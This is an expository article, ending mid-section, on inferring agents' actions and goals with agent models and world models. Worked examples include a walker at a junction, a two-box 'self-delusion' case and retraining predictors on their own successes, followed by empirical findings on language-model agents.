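# Inferring an agent's goals and actions from observed behaviour: the agent model and the world model

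## The two models and how they combine

An agent model gives the probability of each action that an observed agent might take next, based on what has happened so far. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a program. A world model gives the probability of each situation that might follow an action. An observer with both models can predict what the agent will do and what will result, and can sometimes infer the agent's goals and beliefs from a record of its behaviour.

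Several fields use some version of this division. In game theory, the agent model goes back to "fictitious play", a procedure that Brown described in 1951, in which each player predicts an opponent's next move from how often the opponent has made each move before. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, trace the idea from there to chess and poker programs, simulated robot soccer, tutoring software and self-driving vehicles. World models developed separately from work in control engineering, where "system identification" means estimating from data how a system responds to its controls. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, note that computer vision researchers often use "world model" for video generators, while researchers in reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward) use it for a learned rule of how states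 change. The second meaning is the relevant one for predicting an agent.

### States, actions and policies

The standard vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process, a mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step. A *state* s describes the situation at one moment, including everything that affects what happens next. An *action* a is one of the agent's options. An *observation* o is what the agent perceives of the state, which may be all of it or very little. A *policy* π(a|s) is the agent's actual rule for choosing actions, and gives the probability of action a in state s. A *transition* is one step from a state and an action to the next state. A world model describes transitions by T(s'|s,a), the probability of next state s' after action a in state s. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, up to a final state sₙ.

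The agent's policy can differ from the observer's agent model, but both have the same form. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that one can read a policy as an "action model", a conditional prediction whose output is an action. A world model is also a conditional prediction, with the next state as its output. Chu and colleagues still treat the policy as separate from the world model, which it uses.

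*Imitation learning* is learning a policy from recorded behaviour. The record usually consists of state-action pairs, but *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) also classes methods that learn from records of states alone as imitation learning.

*Behaviour cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning, is supervised learning with the state as input and the recorded action as the output to predict. The learner adjusts a policy's parameters to minimise the average difference between the policy's actions and the recorded ones.

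Most work in this literature is meant to build machines that can do what a skilled demonstrator did, so *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) includes the expert acting optimally among the working assumptions of behaviour cloning. An observer who only wants to predict behaviour can drop that assumption. For example, a good agent model of a weak chess player should lose the games that the player loses.

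### A walker at a junction

Suppose an observer has watched a walker reach the same junction on 100 mornings and go left on 70 of them and right on 30. In a case this small, behaviour cloning amounts to counting. The usual objective, as Zhu writes it, is to maximise the sum of log π over all the recorded actions. If p is the probability of going left, that sum is 70 log p + 30 log(1 − p), which peaks where 70/p = 30/(1 − p), at p = 0.7. The agent model therefore assigns a probability of 0.7 to left and 0.3 to right. Fictitious play would give the same numbers.

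In the world model for this neighbourhood, left leads to the café with probability 0.9 and to the square with probability 0.1. Right leads to the library with probability 0.8 and to the square with probability 0.2. These probabilities don't depend on how often this walker goes left, so the observer could have learned them by watching other people.

Multiplying the two models gives a probability for each combination of turn and destination:

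| Turn | Destination | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Café | 0.7 × 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Left | Square | 0.7 × 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Right | Library | 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Right | Square | 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.06 |

Both turns can end at the square, so its probability is 0.07 + 0.06 = 0.13. The forecast for tomorrow is 0.63 for the café, 0.24 for the library and 0.13 for the square.

These figures are less exact than they look. If the mornings are independent, the estimate of 0.7 from 100 mornings has a standard error of about 0.046 and a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.61 to 0.79. Even with a perfect world model, the café figure could then be between about 0.55 and 0.71.

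A probability of 0.7 can also describe a walker who doesn't choose at random. The walker may go left on every dry morning and right on every wet one, so that the probability reflects only the observer's ignorance of the weather. Or the record may combine two people, one of whom always goes left. Zhu describes the same problem in robotics, where datasets often pool demonstrations from many operators and algorithms. A policy cloned from such a dataset approximates the mixture, which can describe the pooled data accurately without describing any individual demonstrator.

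### Why the two models multiply

The multiplication extends from one step to a whole trajectory, thanks to the chain rule of probability: the probability of a sequence is the probability of its first item, times the probability of the next item given the first, and so on to the end. Taken in order of time, a trajectory alternates between actions and states, so the chain rule gives

p(s₀, a₀, …, sₙ) = p(s₀) × ∏ₜ p(aₜ | s₀, a₀, …, sₜ) × p(sₜ₊₁ | s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ)

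where the product ∏ₜ runs from t = 0 to n − 1. Nothing about the agent or the world has gone into this yet. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, state the general result: any joint distribution over actions and states splits into one part for the actions and one for the states, with each item depending only on what came before it.

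Two assumptions shorten the factors. If the current state really does hold everything that bears on what happens next, the earlier history adds nothing once the state and action are known, and the factor for the next state becomes T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ). If the agent also chooses by the current state alone, the factor for the action becomes π(aₜ|sₜ). What remains is

p(trajectory) = p(s₀) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ).

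For the walker, who always starts at the junction, p(s₀) is 1 and the product has a single step. In practice the observer knows neither the true policy nor the true transition probabilities, and uses the agent model and the world model instead.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which some terms involve only the policy and the others only the transitions. An observer can therefore fit the agent model to recorded actions and the world model to recorded transitions separately, even from different data, but does not have to. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent, the environment and the combined stream as three different things to model, and a joint predictor of the combined stream need not be divided into two parts.

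Often the observer cares about the places and not the turns. Summing over the actions gives the probability of moving from one state to another, whatever the agent did to get there:

p(s'|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) T(s'|s,a).

This is the sum that gave 0.13 for the square. *IL-flOw* (2022), a paper on imitating behaviour from records without actions, uses it as an integral for continuous actions. The full calculation soon becomes impractical over many steps, because twenty successive left-or-right choices make more than a million possible sequences, even if each action has only one possible result. Observers therefore usually sample instead. They draw an action from the agent model, draw a next state from the world model, and repeat. Each simulated future is called a *rollout*, and the share of rollouts that end in a given place estimates the probability of ending there, although small errors in either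 model can accumulate over the steps.

A finished record makes it easy to let an action depend on later states by mistake. An action may depend only on what came before it because, as Ziebart and colleagues put it, future states have no causal influence on earlier actions. The later states in the record are still very informative about the action. The walker went right on every morning that ended at the library, and with probability 0.06/0.13, or about 0.46, on mornings that ended at the square. Zhu calls a model that infers the action from a transition an inverse dynamics model. Such a model is well suited to filling in a turn that nobody recorded, but it is useless as a policy, because the probability of going right is still 0.3 at the junction, before anyone knows where the morning will end.

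### Agents with memory and agents with a partial view

Many agents' choices depend on more than the current state. Suppose the record still shows 70 lefts and 30 rights, but the walker never goes right two mornings running. About 30 of the 70 lefts are then followed by a right, so a better agent model gives right a probability of 0 after a right and about 0.43 after a left. The model without memory gives two rights in a row a probability of 0.09, although this never happens in the record.

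The factorisation still holds, because the chain rule included the whole history from the start. The observer either replaces π(aₜ|sₜ) with π(aₜ|hₜ), where hₜ is the history up to time t, or includes yesterday's turn in today's state. Both options require more data. Albrecht and Stone point out that if a prediction depends on the last n observations and each can take m values, there are up to mⁿ separate distributions to store. Ten mornings of left or right turns give 1,024 possible histories, and the observer has seen only 100 mornings. Using too little history makes the predictions unreliable, while using too much makes learning slow. Many of the methods they survey assume that the observer already knows which parts of the history matter, or can derive them from the record. Some try to find the relevant parts automatically. One of these counts actions separately for different subsets of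 the recent history, then uses the subset that gives the most certain prediction.

An agent that cannot see the state also has to act on its history of observations and actions, hₜ = (o₀, a₀, …, oₜ), because it cannot follow a rule π(a|s), however simple its world is. For an observer who sees the same history, each step contributes π(aₜ|hₜ) × p(oₜ₊₁|hₜ,aₜ) to the probability of the trajectory. The second factor combines how the world changes, how its state produces observations, and how much the history reveals about the hidden state. Chen and Ziebart's *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* uses this form for an engineer who knows the controller and has to estimate the system, the reverse of the usual observer's problem.

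The standard summary of such a history is the *belief state*, a probability for each state the world might be in. Zhu sets out the update in two steps, prediction and correction:

new belief in s' ∝ p(o|s') × Σₛ T(s'|s,a) × old belief in s

where ∝ means "proportional to". Say the walker turns left in thick fog. The prediction step gives 0.9 for the café and 0.1 for the square. Then comes a smell of coffee, which is, let us say, eight times as likely at the café as at the square. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of 9 to 1 by 8, and at 72 to 1 the walker can be about 98.6 per cent sure of having reached the café.

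Inference is harder when the agent and the observer see different parts of the scene. A poker player bets based on cards that nobody else can see, and a model of the player has to account for them. In robot soccer, another example from Albrecht and Stone, even the actions may be hidden, so an observer has to infer a pass from changes in the ball's position and speed.

### Two senses of "agent model"

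Up to this point an agent model has been an estimate of a policy, with situations going in and action probabilities coming out. Albrecht and Stone call the building of such a model "policy reconstruction". Other authors use the same two words for something a good deal larger. For Hu and Shu (2023), in *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models*, an agent model contains at least four components:

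- a goal, which defines a reward function and may also include the cost of acting;
- a belief about the current state, for agents that see only part of it;
- a world model of the agent's own;
- a planner, which searches for actions that reach the goal by simulating ahead in that world model.

An agent's world model need not match the world. For example, a basketball may land somewhere other than where the thrower imagined. Calling this component the *subjective world model* separates what the agent expects from what the observer knows. This distinction matters most when the agent has false beliefs. *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) makes the same distinction in its notation. The agent has a policy, which is a distribution over its own actions, and a distribution over the observations it expects. The environment that produces the actual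 observations is a separate system.

Hu and Shu also distinguish two uses of agent models. A robot fetching a cup uses a "level-0" model, which represents how it pursues its own goal. An onlooker uses a "level-1" model, which represents another agent, to explain the robot's search by what the robot wants and where it believes the cup is. An observer in the sense used here always uses a model at level 1 or above.

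A model of the walker in the broad sense might consist of a taste for coffee, a belief that the café is open, a mental map on which left leads to the café, and a habit of planning one street ahead. We can derive a narrow model from it by running the planner at the junction and recording how often it picks left. We can't recover the broad model from the narrow one, because a walker who merely dislikes the street on the right could leave the same record.

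Which sense is more useful depends on what information the observer has. The narrow model needs no theory of what the agent wants, and it can capture habits that serve no purpose. But it may need many observations, and Albrecht and Stone note that it is difficult to generalise from observed actions when the agent's preferences are unknown. The broad model can predict what the walker will do at a junction where nobody has ever seen them, but only if its assumptions about goals, beliefs and planning are roughly right, and it relies on many more assumptions than the narrow model. It seems clearest to reserve "agent model" for anything that outputs action probabilities, and to name goals, beliefs and subjective world models separately when they are involved.

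### What an observer may want to know

The agent model is enough to predict the walker's next turn, which is left with probability 0.7. Predicting where the walker will end up takes both models, which together give the forecast of 0.63, 0.24 and 0.13 for the three destinations. Neither model contains the walker's goal, and neither does their product.

Where the walker ends up does not reliably show what the walker wants. The walker ends up at the square on about 13 mornings in 100, but may never have wanted to go there. The most common destination, the café, is no more reliable, since someone who goes left for the sunny side of the street will also often end up there. For many purposes this does not matter. The café's owner can order milk knowing only that the walker comes with probability 0.63. But a rival who wants to predict whether the walker would follow the café across town needs to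 know whether the walker goes left for the coffee or for the sun.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the same gap as one between how an expert solves a task and why the expert behaves that way. Imitation addresses the how, and for the why they point to inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. Any such method needs a *choice rule*, which is an assumption about how goals and beliefs turn into actions, including how often and in what way the agent errs. Neither the counts at the junction nor the map of the streets can supply this rule. With a choice rule, an observer can ask which goals would have made 70 lefts and 30 rights likely. This is called inverse planning.

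## One joint predictor or two separate models

An observer can forecast the walker's mornings without modelling the walker and the streets separately. A single model can learn from the record how often each pair of turn and destination occurs and how the pairs change from one morning to the next. Such a joint predictor treats actions and observations as one stream. Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, predict each item of a sequence from the items before it, and they can learn far more complicated streams than this one.

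Separate agent and world models forecast the stream no better than a good joint predictor does. Separating them matters when the observer asks about actions the agent never takes, or when the agent acts on information missing from the record.

### Three things to model

Baltieri and colleagues classify models by the *channel* they describe. A channel is a rule that takes a sequence of inputs and gives probabilities for a sequence of outputs. A world model describes the environment channel, which takes actions and gives observations, and an agent model describes the agent channel, which takes observations and gives actions. A joint predictor describes the realised joint process, the stream of actions and observations that the agent and environment produce together. This process has no inputs.

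One way to compare the three is to count the situations that an exact model of each must distinguish. Two histories count as the same situation if they lead to the same predictions about the future, and each group of equivalent histories is a *causal state*. For the environment channel, the two histories must give the same predictions of the observations that would follow every possible sequence of actions, including sequences that nobody would choose. For the joint process, they only have to give the same predictions of what will actually happen.

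The difference can be very large even in a tiny world. Baltieri and colleagues imagine an environment with one hidden bit, like a coin under a cloth. The action "reset" tosses the coin again, and the action "hold" leaves it alone. After either action, a sensor reports heads or tails, with a fixed probability of error below one half, say 0.1. The agent is a simple controller that resets, holds once, and holds a second time only if the report after the first hold is heads. It then repeats the routine.

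An exact model of this environment needs infinitely many states. During a run of holds, each report of heads multiplies the odds that the coin shows heads by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each report of tails divides them by 9. Starting from even odds, successive reports of heads give odds of 9, 81, 729 and so on without limit. Each of these odds gives a different probability for the next report, so no two of these histories are equivalent.

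The controller never holds more than twice in a row, however, so most of these histories never occur. The joint process has only five causal states:

| What the controller does next | Probability that the coin now shows heads | Probability that the next report is heads |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | Irrelevant | 0.50 |
| First hold, after a report of heads | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| First hold, after a report of tails | 0.10 | 0.18 |
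| Second hold, after heads and heads | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Second hold, after tails and heads | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The agent channel has three causal states, one for each stage of the routine.

Baltieri and colleagues also define a *support-restricted* environment model, which lies between the full environment model and the joint one. It still takes actions as inputs, but it gives ordinary outputs only for actions that the agent has some chance of taking at that point. Any other action produces a failure symbol and sends the model to a *sink*, a state that it never leaves and in which every input produces the same symbol. In the coin example, this model has six states, the five above plus the sink. Querying what a hold would show when the controller is about to reset sends the model to the sink.

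### Actions the agent never takes

Baltieri and colleagues prove that the joint model completely determines the restricted environment model. The probability of a result given an action is the probability of the two together divided by the probability of the action. For the walker, the joint predictor gives a probability of 0.70 to a left turn and 0.63 to a left turn that ends at the café. Dividing 0.63 by 0.70 gives 0.9, the world model's probability that a left turn ends at the café.

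The division is 0/0 for an action with probability zero. Suppose the junction also has a footpath straight ahead that the walker never takes. A joint predictor that gives the footpath a probability of zero is exactly right about every morning, but it contains no information about where the footpath leads. Watching the same walker on more mornings wouldn't help, because the record would be the same whether the footpath led to the river or back to the café. A neural network will still produce some number if an observer feeds it a history in which the walker goes straight on, but that number reflects how the network happens to extrapolate. The observer can learn where the footpath leads from a map or from other people who use it, and a separate world model can include that information.

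In practice the boundary is gradual. If the walker had taken the footpath once in the 100 mornings, the joint predictor would have one example to learn from, while a world model fitted to the whole neighbourhood might have thousands. The café's owner can ignore the footpath, but a town planner needs to account for it to predict what would happen if it became the only way through.

The five states in the coin example describe the environment and the controller together, and a different controller could require many more. So a researcher who looks for a world model inside a network trained on this controller's behaviour, and finds five states, can't infer from them that the environment is simple.

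An observer cannot always build the joint model by combining exact models of the two channels. Baltieri and colleagues show that this works if the pair of states, one from each model, contains all the information from the past that is relevant to the joint future. The joint process then has at most as many causal states as there are pairs. But each separate model contains only the information needed for its own predictions, so it may omit a correlation between agent and environment that the joint forecast needs.

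### Joint predictors that contain the split

A joint predictor may develop something like the two models by itself. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) proves that two parts in a feedback loop can generate any joint stream of two sets of symbols. Each part has its own memory and takes the other's outputs as its inputs. The proof relies on a version of the chain rule that follows the order of events. Since the result holds for every stream, finding a way to split a stream into two such parts is no evidence that two agents exist. There may also be several ways to split the same stream.

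Separate beliefs about the two parts take fewer numbers to describe than a single belief about both. Suppose each part has three hidden states, and the second part chooses among three actions. A single belief about both hidden states and the action takes 26 numbers (3 × 3 × 3 combinations, less one because probabilities sum to 1). Two separate beliefs take 10, and they lose nothing if the parts start out uncorrelated. The gap widens quickly with more agents. For a version of the game of telephone, in which each agent passes messages to the next, Ehrlich and colleagues calculate that separate beliefs need 8 dimensions per agent. Five agents therefore need 40 dimensions, compared with 59,048 for a single belief.

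To see whether networks exploit this, they trained small transformers to predict streams generated by two known machines. They then fitted a linear map from the network's internal activity to the beliefs that a perfect Bayesian observer would hold about each machine. The map recovered both sets of beliefs almost exactly, with an R² of at least 0.992. They also replaced the part of the activity corresponding to one machine with activity from a different sequence. The network's forecast moved about 98 per cent of the way to what a Bayesian observer with the substituted belief would predict. This kind of steering did not work for every process they tried.

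Hiding one machine's actions from the network increases the number of dimensions needed for prediction. In one set of streams, exact prediction took 8 dimensions when both sides were visible and about 22 when one was hidden. The trained networks also used more dimensions, rising from an average of 16 to 27. An observer who logs the walker's destinations but not the turns may therefore have a harder prediction problem, even though there is less to predict.

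These results come from small networks trained on artificial streams with known answers, so it remains open whether large language models keep separate beliefs about the people whose text they process. When a network learns the split from the joint stream, the stream determines how each part responds to inputs that occur in it, but not how it responds to other inputs.

### The prize and the frog

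The problems so far have come from actions missing from the record. A common action can also mislead if the agent chose it for a reason that isn't in the record.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from a record that shows which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

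This model is a perfect forecaster. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts the prize with certainty, because only one arrangement fits the expert's choice.

Now suppose that a machine uses the model to choose a box. It samples a box, say box 1, adds this action to the history, and uses the model to predict what comes next. The history is the same as if the expert had opened box 1, so the model again predicts the prize with certainty. The true probability is 1/2, since the machine picked at random. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*, because the machine's own action is treated as evidence of the prize's location, which the machine never observed. A bigger model or a longer record wouldn't help, because the model already fits the record perfectly.

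The correction is to treat the machine's action as an *intervention*, written do(a), which means that something outside the model set the action without regard to the hidden arrangement. Let θ stand for the arrangement, a for the action and o for what the box turns out to contain. The two ways of updating on a and o are:

conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a|θ) × P(o|θ,a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o|θ,a)

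The only difference is the factor P(a|θ), which measures how strongly the choice of action points to each arrangement. Before anyone looks inside box 1, the two calculations compare as follows:

| | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that the prize is in box 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Factor for the action, if the prize is in box 1 | 1 | Omitted |
| Factor for the action, if the prize is in box 2 | 0 | Omitted |
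| Posterior probability that the prize is in box 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Predicted probability of finding the prize | 1 | 1/2 |
| Correct if the box was chosen by | The expert | Someone who doesn't know the arrangement |

The answer also depends on whether the player's choice determines where the prize is. If a stagehand put the prize into whichever box the player had chosen, both calculations would correctly give 1.

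An observer who only watches should condition on the expert's choice, because it is evidence of where the prize is. Simulated futures are also accurate if the joint predictor generates both the actions and the results, because every simulated expert then finds the prize, as real experts do. The mistake occurs when a sampled action is carried out in the real world, or when the observer asks what would have happened if the expert had been made to open the other box.

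Hidden causes can also make the forecast wrong when the probabilities from two separate models are multiplied. Suppose road works block the left-hand street on 10 mornings in 100 and divert anyone who goes left to the square. People in general reach the café on 90 per cent of their left turns, so the world model gives 0.9, as before. But this walker reads the notices, goes right on all ten blocked mornings, and still goes left on 70 mornings out of 100. All 70 left turns end at the café, so the correct forecast for the café is 0.70, but multiplying the two models' probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.

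The error comes from putting the wrong conditional probability into the chain rule. The rule requires the probability of the café given that *this walker* went left, which is 1, but the world model gives the probability for someone who goes left regardless of the notices. A joint predictor trained on the walker's mornings forecasts correctly without information about road works. The observer with two models has to add the notices to the state so that both models can depend on them.

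### When conditioning and intervening agree

The two posteriors are identical if the action is equally likely under every hidden cause θ, because P(a|θ) then cancels out. They also give the same predictions if θ is already known. For example, someone who can see through the boxes learns nothing more about the arrangement from the choice of box. Ortega and colleagues add that in many domains the observations are rich enough to reveal θ almost at once, which makes the error negligible.

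Between these cases, the size of the error depends on how much of the evidence comes from the actions and how much from the environment's responses. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) give the example of a self-driving car that learns from human drivers. The drivers have heard the weather forecast and slow down when there is ice, even if they can't see it. If the car, which has no forecast, treats its own speed as it would treat a human driver's, it will infer from driving fast that there is no ice. Vuorio and colleagues expect the error to be large when the expert acts predictably on the hidden cause and the environment responds noisily, because most of the evidence in a demonstration is then in the actions. If the environment's responses reveal the cause clearly, the two calculations give nearly the same result.

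A slot-machine example from Ortega and colleagues shows how the error can reinforce itself. One of the machine's five arms pays with probability 0.75, and each of the others with probability 0.25. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. An imitator who doesn't know which arm is best starts by pulling one at random, arm 3, which pays nothing. That loss is three times as likely if arm 3 is an ordinary arm as if it is the best one, so it should count against arm 3. But an imitator who conditions on its own pull also treats the pull as evidence, and an expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best. The odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any other arm, therefore rise by a factor of 6/3 = 2 after a loss and 6 × 3 = 18 after a win.

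Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty pulls for each method, with arm 1 as the best arm. In one conditioning run, the imitator pulled arm 3 nineteen times and won five times. It settled on arm 2 in another run and found arm 1 in only one. In all three intervention runs, it tried several arms and ended up mostly pulling arm 1. Six runs are too few to measure the difference between the methods, but the arithmetic above explains the pattern.

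### Learning to intervene

A model that only predicts the next item of a stream can't carry out the correction, because it has learned the combined result of P(a|θ) and P(o|θ,a) and has no way to remove one of them. Ortega and colleagues propose training the model with an expert who sees θ and is available throughout training. The machine samples an action and takes it, and the expert then reveals what they would have done. Training raises the probability of the expert's action, but the interaction continues from the machine's action. In the limit, the machine learns to predict the expert's next action while treating its own past actions as interventions.

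This method, which they call *counterfactual teaching*, doesn't work with recorded demonstrations. Once the machine's action differs from the recorded one, the recording doesn't show what would happen next. Switching to another demonstration that began with the machine's action doesn't solve this, because the expert in it may have been responding to a different θ. Ortega and colleagues conclude that demonstrations are insufficient without added assumptions about the hidden cause.

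A year later Vuorio and colleagues found severe assumptions that suffice. The hidden cause must stay fixed within each demonstration, and there must be infinitely many demonstrations, each infinitely long and repeatedly visiting every combination of state and action. One can then fit a separate policy and a separate table of transitions to each demonstration. To act, the imitator weights each demonstration by how well its transitions explain the results so far, and follows the weighted average of the policies. It doesn't count its own actions as evidence when setting the weights. It can leave them out only because the policies and transitions were fitted separately, and this is perhaps the clearest example of something that separate models can do and a joint predictor can't. For realistic amounts of data, Vuorio and colleagues let the imitator explore the environment and learn from the results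 how to infer the hidden cause.

Self-delusion differs from *causal confusion*, in which a cloned policy relies on features that merely correlate with the expert's reasons for acting. Causal confusion can occur even when the policy has all the information the expert had.

### Asking a predictor how to succeed

A predictor can also serve as an agent. The Decision Transformer (Chen et al., 2021) is a sequence model that learns from trajectories labelled with their outcomes. To get good play, the user supplies the label for success and samples actions that are likely given that label.

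*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can go wrong even when nothing about the environment is hidden. In its example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Playing three diamonds always wins, so it is the best strategy. Playing a heart in the first round wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses.

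The model learns from players who choose at random. A quarter of those who start with a diamond win, because they need two more diamonds. Half of those who start with a heart win. Only one in three winners therefore started with a diamond, so the model, when conditioned on winning, opens with a heart two times out of three. But if it opens with a diamond, the same conditioning makes it play diamonds in the next two rounds, and it wins every time. Its first move is suited to a player who chooses at random afterwards, but the model doesn't. Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*. They measure it by summing, over all states, how far the policy shifts when conditioned on success, so a fully coherent policy wouldn't shift.

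Their remedy is to retrain the model on its own successful games, and to repeat this. They prove that the policy converges to an optimal one, provided that the game has a finite length, success is all or nothing, and the original policy gives every action some probability in every state. In the card game one can follow the process by hand:

| Policy | Probability of opening with a diamond | Probability of winning |
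|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Conditioned on winning | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Retrained once and conditioned again | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Retrained twice and conditioned again | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Retrained three times and conditioned again | 4/5 | 9/10 |

The first step makes the opening move worse, although the chance of winning rises. After that the odds of a diamond double each time.

Douglas and colleagues tested the idea on noughts and crosses, against an opponent who moved at random. They trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games, conditioned it on victory, and retrained it twice on 10,000 of its own games. With a win counting 1 and a draw 0.5, its average score when it moved first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 and then to 0.83. Measured incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees coherence only in the limit, but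 the experiment gives much more support to the claim that retraining improves play than to the claim about why it does.

A second experiment tested whether retraining cures self-delusion. The task was to open a padlock by setting 15 switches. Ten had the same correct setting in every game, while the other five varied, and only the experts in the training data knew the full code. The model learned the ten fixed settings. It also learned that a padlock opens once an expert has finished with the switches, so it predicted success after its own guesses. Douglas and colleagues retrained it on its own games, with the failures marked as failures. The divergence between its predicted and actual distributions of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. As one would expect, retraining corrected the model's overconfidence but did not teach it the five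 varying settings.

The games used in this retraining included their real results, and retraining without real results can do harm. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's own output is simply added to its training text, learning from that text will confirm the model's delusions.

Retraining also creates a problem for an observer, because as the model becomes a better player, it describes the people in the record less accurately. After enough rounds of retraining, the card model would open with a diamond almost every time, though the players it was meant to describe chose at random. An observer who wants both a forecast of the agent and advice on how to act should keep the original model for the forecast.

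### Evidence from language-model agents

In a conversation, actions and observations are both text, and a language model's own sentences join the same context as everyone else's. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that wrongly guesses that a paper's author is called Maxwell. The people who wrote its training text usually knew whose paper they were discussing, so the model treats the name in its context as evidence that Maxwell is the author and repeats the mistake with more confidence.

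Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this directly in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. They gave Google's Gemma 2 models text versions of a slot machine with ten arms, together with a history of earlier pulls. They generated the history with a random policy and repeated its last action up to 100 times, so an action's frequency did not indicate its quality. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, still chose the most frequent action 96 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the model with 27 billion. The larger model tended instead to settle early on the best arm it had seen and leave others untried, which is a failure to explore rather than a misreading of its own actions.

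Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning and its results made them explore more, though still less than they should. But the language-model agents in *When Greedy Wins* (2025) stopped exploring sooner after such training than before it. In a given game, they chose the best arm either almost always or hardly ever. So training on real results doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep looking for the results that would correct it.

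Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a related effect in a task with no hidden information. At each turn, the model was given a word and had to look up its value in a list and add it to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at the hundredth turn was somewhat lower than at the start even with a flawless history, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. Larger models were no less affected, but models that reason at length before answering were not affected. One explanation is that a model trained to continue text treats an error-ridden history as the work of an error-prone writer, and so makes more errors itself. The hidden cause would then be the writer's competence, which would make this case more like the card game than the two boxes. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon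 Reliability* (2026) sets this result beside a finding by Laban and colleagues that models don't recover after taking a wrong turn in a conversation.

The closest parallel to the prize and the frog comes from on-policy self-distillation, a way of training language models. One copy of the model, the student, attempts a problem, and a second copy, the teacher, which has seen the reference answer, shows how it would continue at each point. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DAPD*, counted how often the student asserted an answer without support and then reasoned as if the answer were known. Averaged over five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, such claims rose during training from 13 to 37 per 10,000 outputs, and accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 59.6 to 53.2 per cent. When Wu and colleagues changed the training so that student and teacher both saw a complete solution, unsupported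 claims were 45 per cent less common late in training and accuracy was 6.2 points higher.

This is a little surprising, because the student practises on its own attempts while an informed expert shows what to do, much as in counterfactual teaching. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests a reason. Under a standard training objective, the best such a student can do is match the average of its possible teachers, each of whom has seen a different possible answer. This is sensible with slot machines, since an imitator who acts on a guess soon finds out whether the arm pays. But every teacher in the average writes with the confidence of someone who has seen the answer, and a student working through a proof alone may get no result that exposes a bad guess.

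## Learning the agent model from recorded behaviour

At a single junction, an observer can learn an agent model by counting turns. Counting doesn't work for most records because no situation recurs often enough. A driver, for example, never meets exactly the same traffic twice. The observer therefore needs a model that generalises from one situation to similar ones, and behaviour cloning usually uses a neural network for this.

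### What a clone converges to

The standard measure of the network's error is the *log-loss*, −log q(a|s), where q(a|s) is the probability the network gave to the action the agent took. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Training minimises the average loss over the record.

The walker went left on 70 mornings out of 100. An agent model that gives left a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.611 on this record, compared with 0.693 for a model that gives 0.5 and 0.765 for one that gives 0.9. The last model correctly treats left as the more common turn, but it has the highest loss of the three because it is overconfident.

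More generally, let p(a|s) be the share of each action among the recorded visits to state s. The average loss in that state is

H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The first term, the entropy, measures how unpredictable the actions are to someone who knows only s, and training can't reduce it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's probabilities are from the recorded shares, and is zero only when the two are equal. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the clone therefore converges to p(a|s), which includes the agent's mistakes. The loss doesn't constrain the network's probabilities for states that never occur in the record.

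The lowest achievable loss depends on what the observer includes in the state. For example, if the weather alone determines the walker's turns, including it reduces the loss from 0.611 to 0.

Many robotics systems clone continuous actions, such as steering angles, by minimising squared error instead of log-loss. The prediction that minimises this error is the average action, which may be one that nobody takes. If half the walkers pass a fountain 30 degrees to the left and half pass it 30 degrees to the right, the average heading leads straight into the fountain. A model trained with log-loss can predict both routes if it can represent a distribution with two peaks.

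Log-loss doesn't solve the problem of pooled records, though. The mixture that the clone converges to is a weighted average of the individual policies:

q(a|s) = Σᵢ wᵢ(s) πᵢ(a|s)

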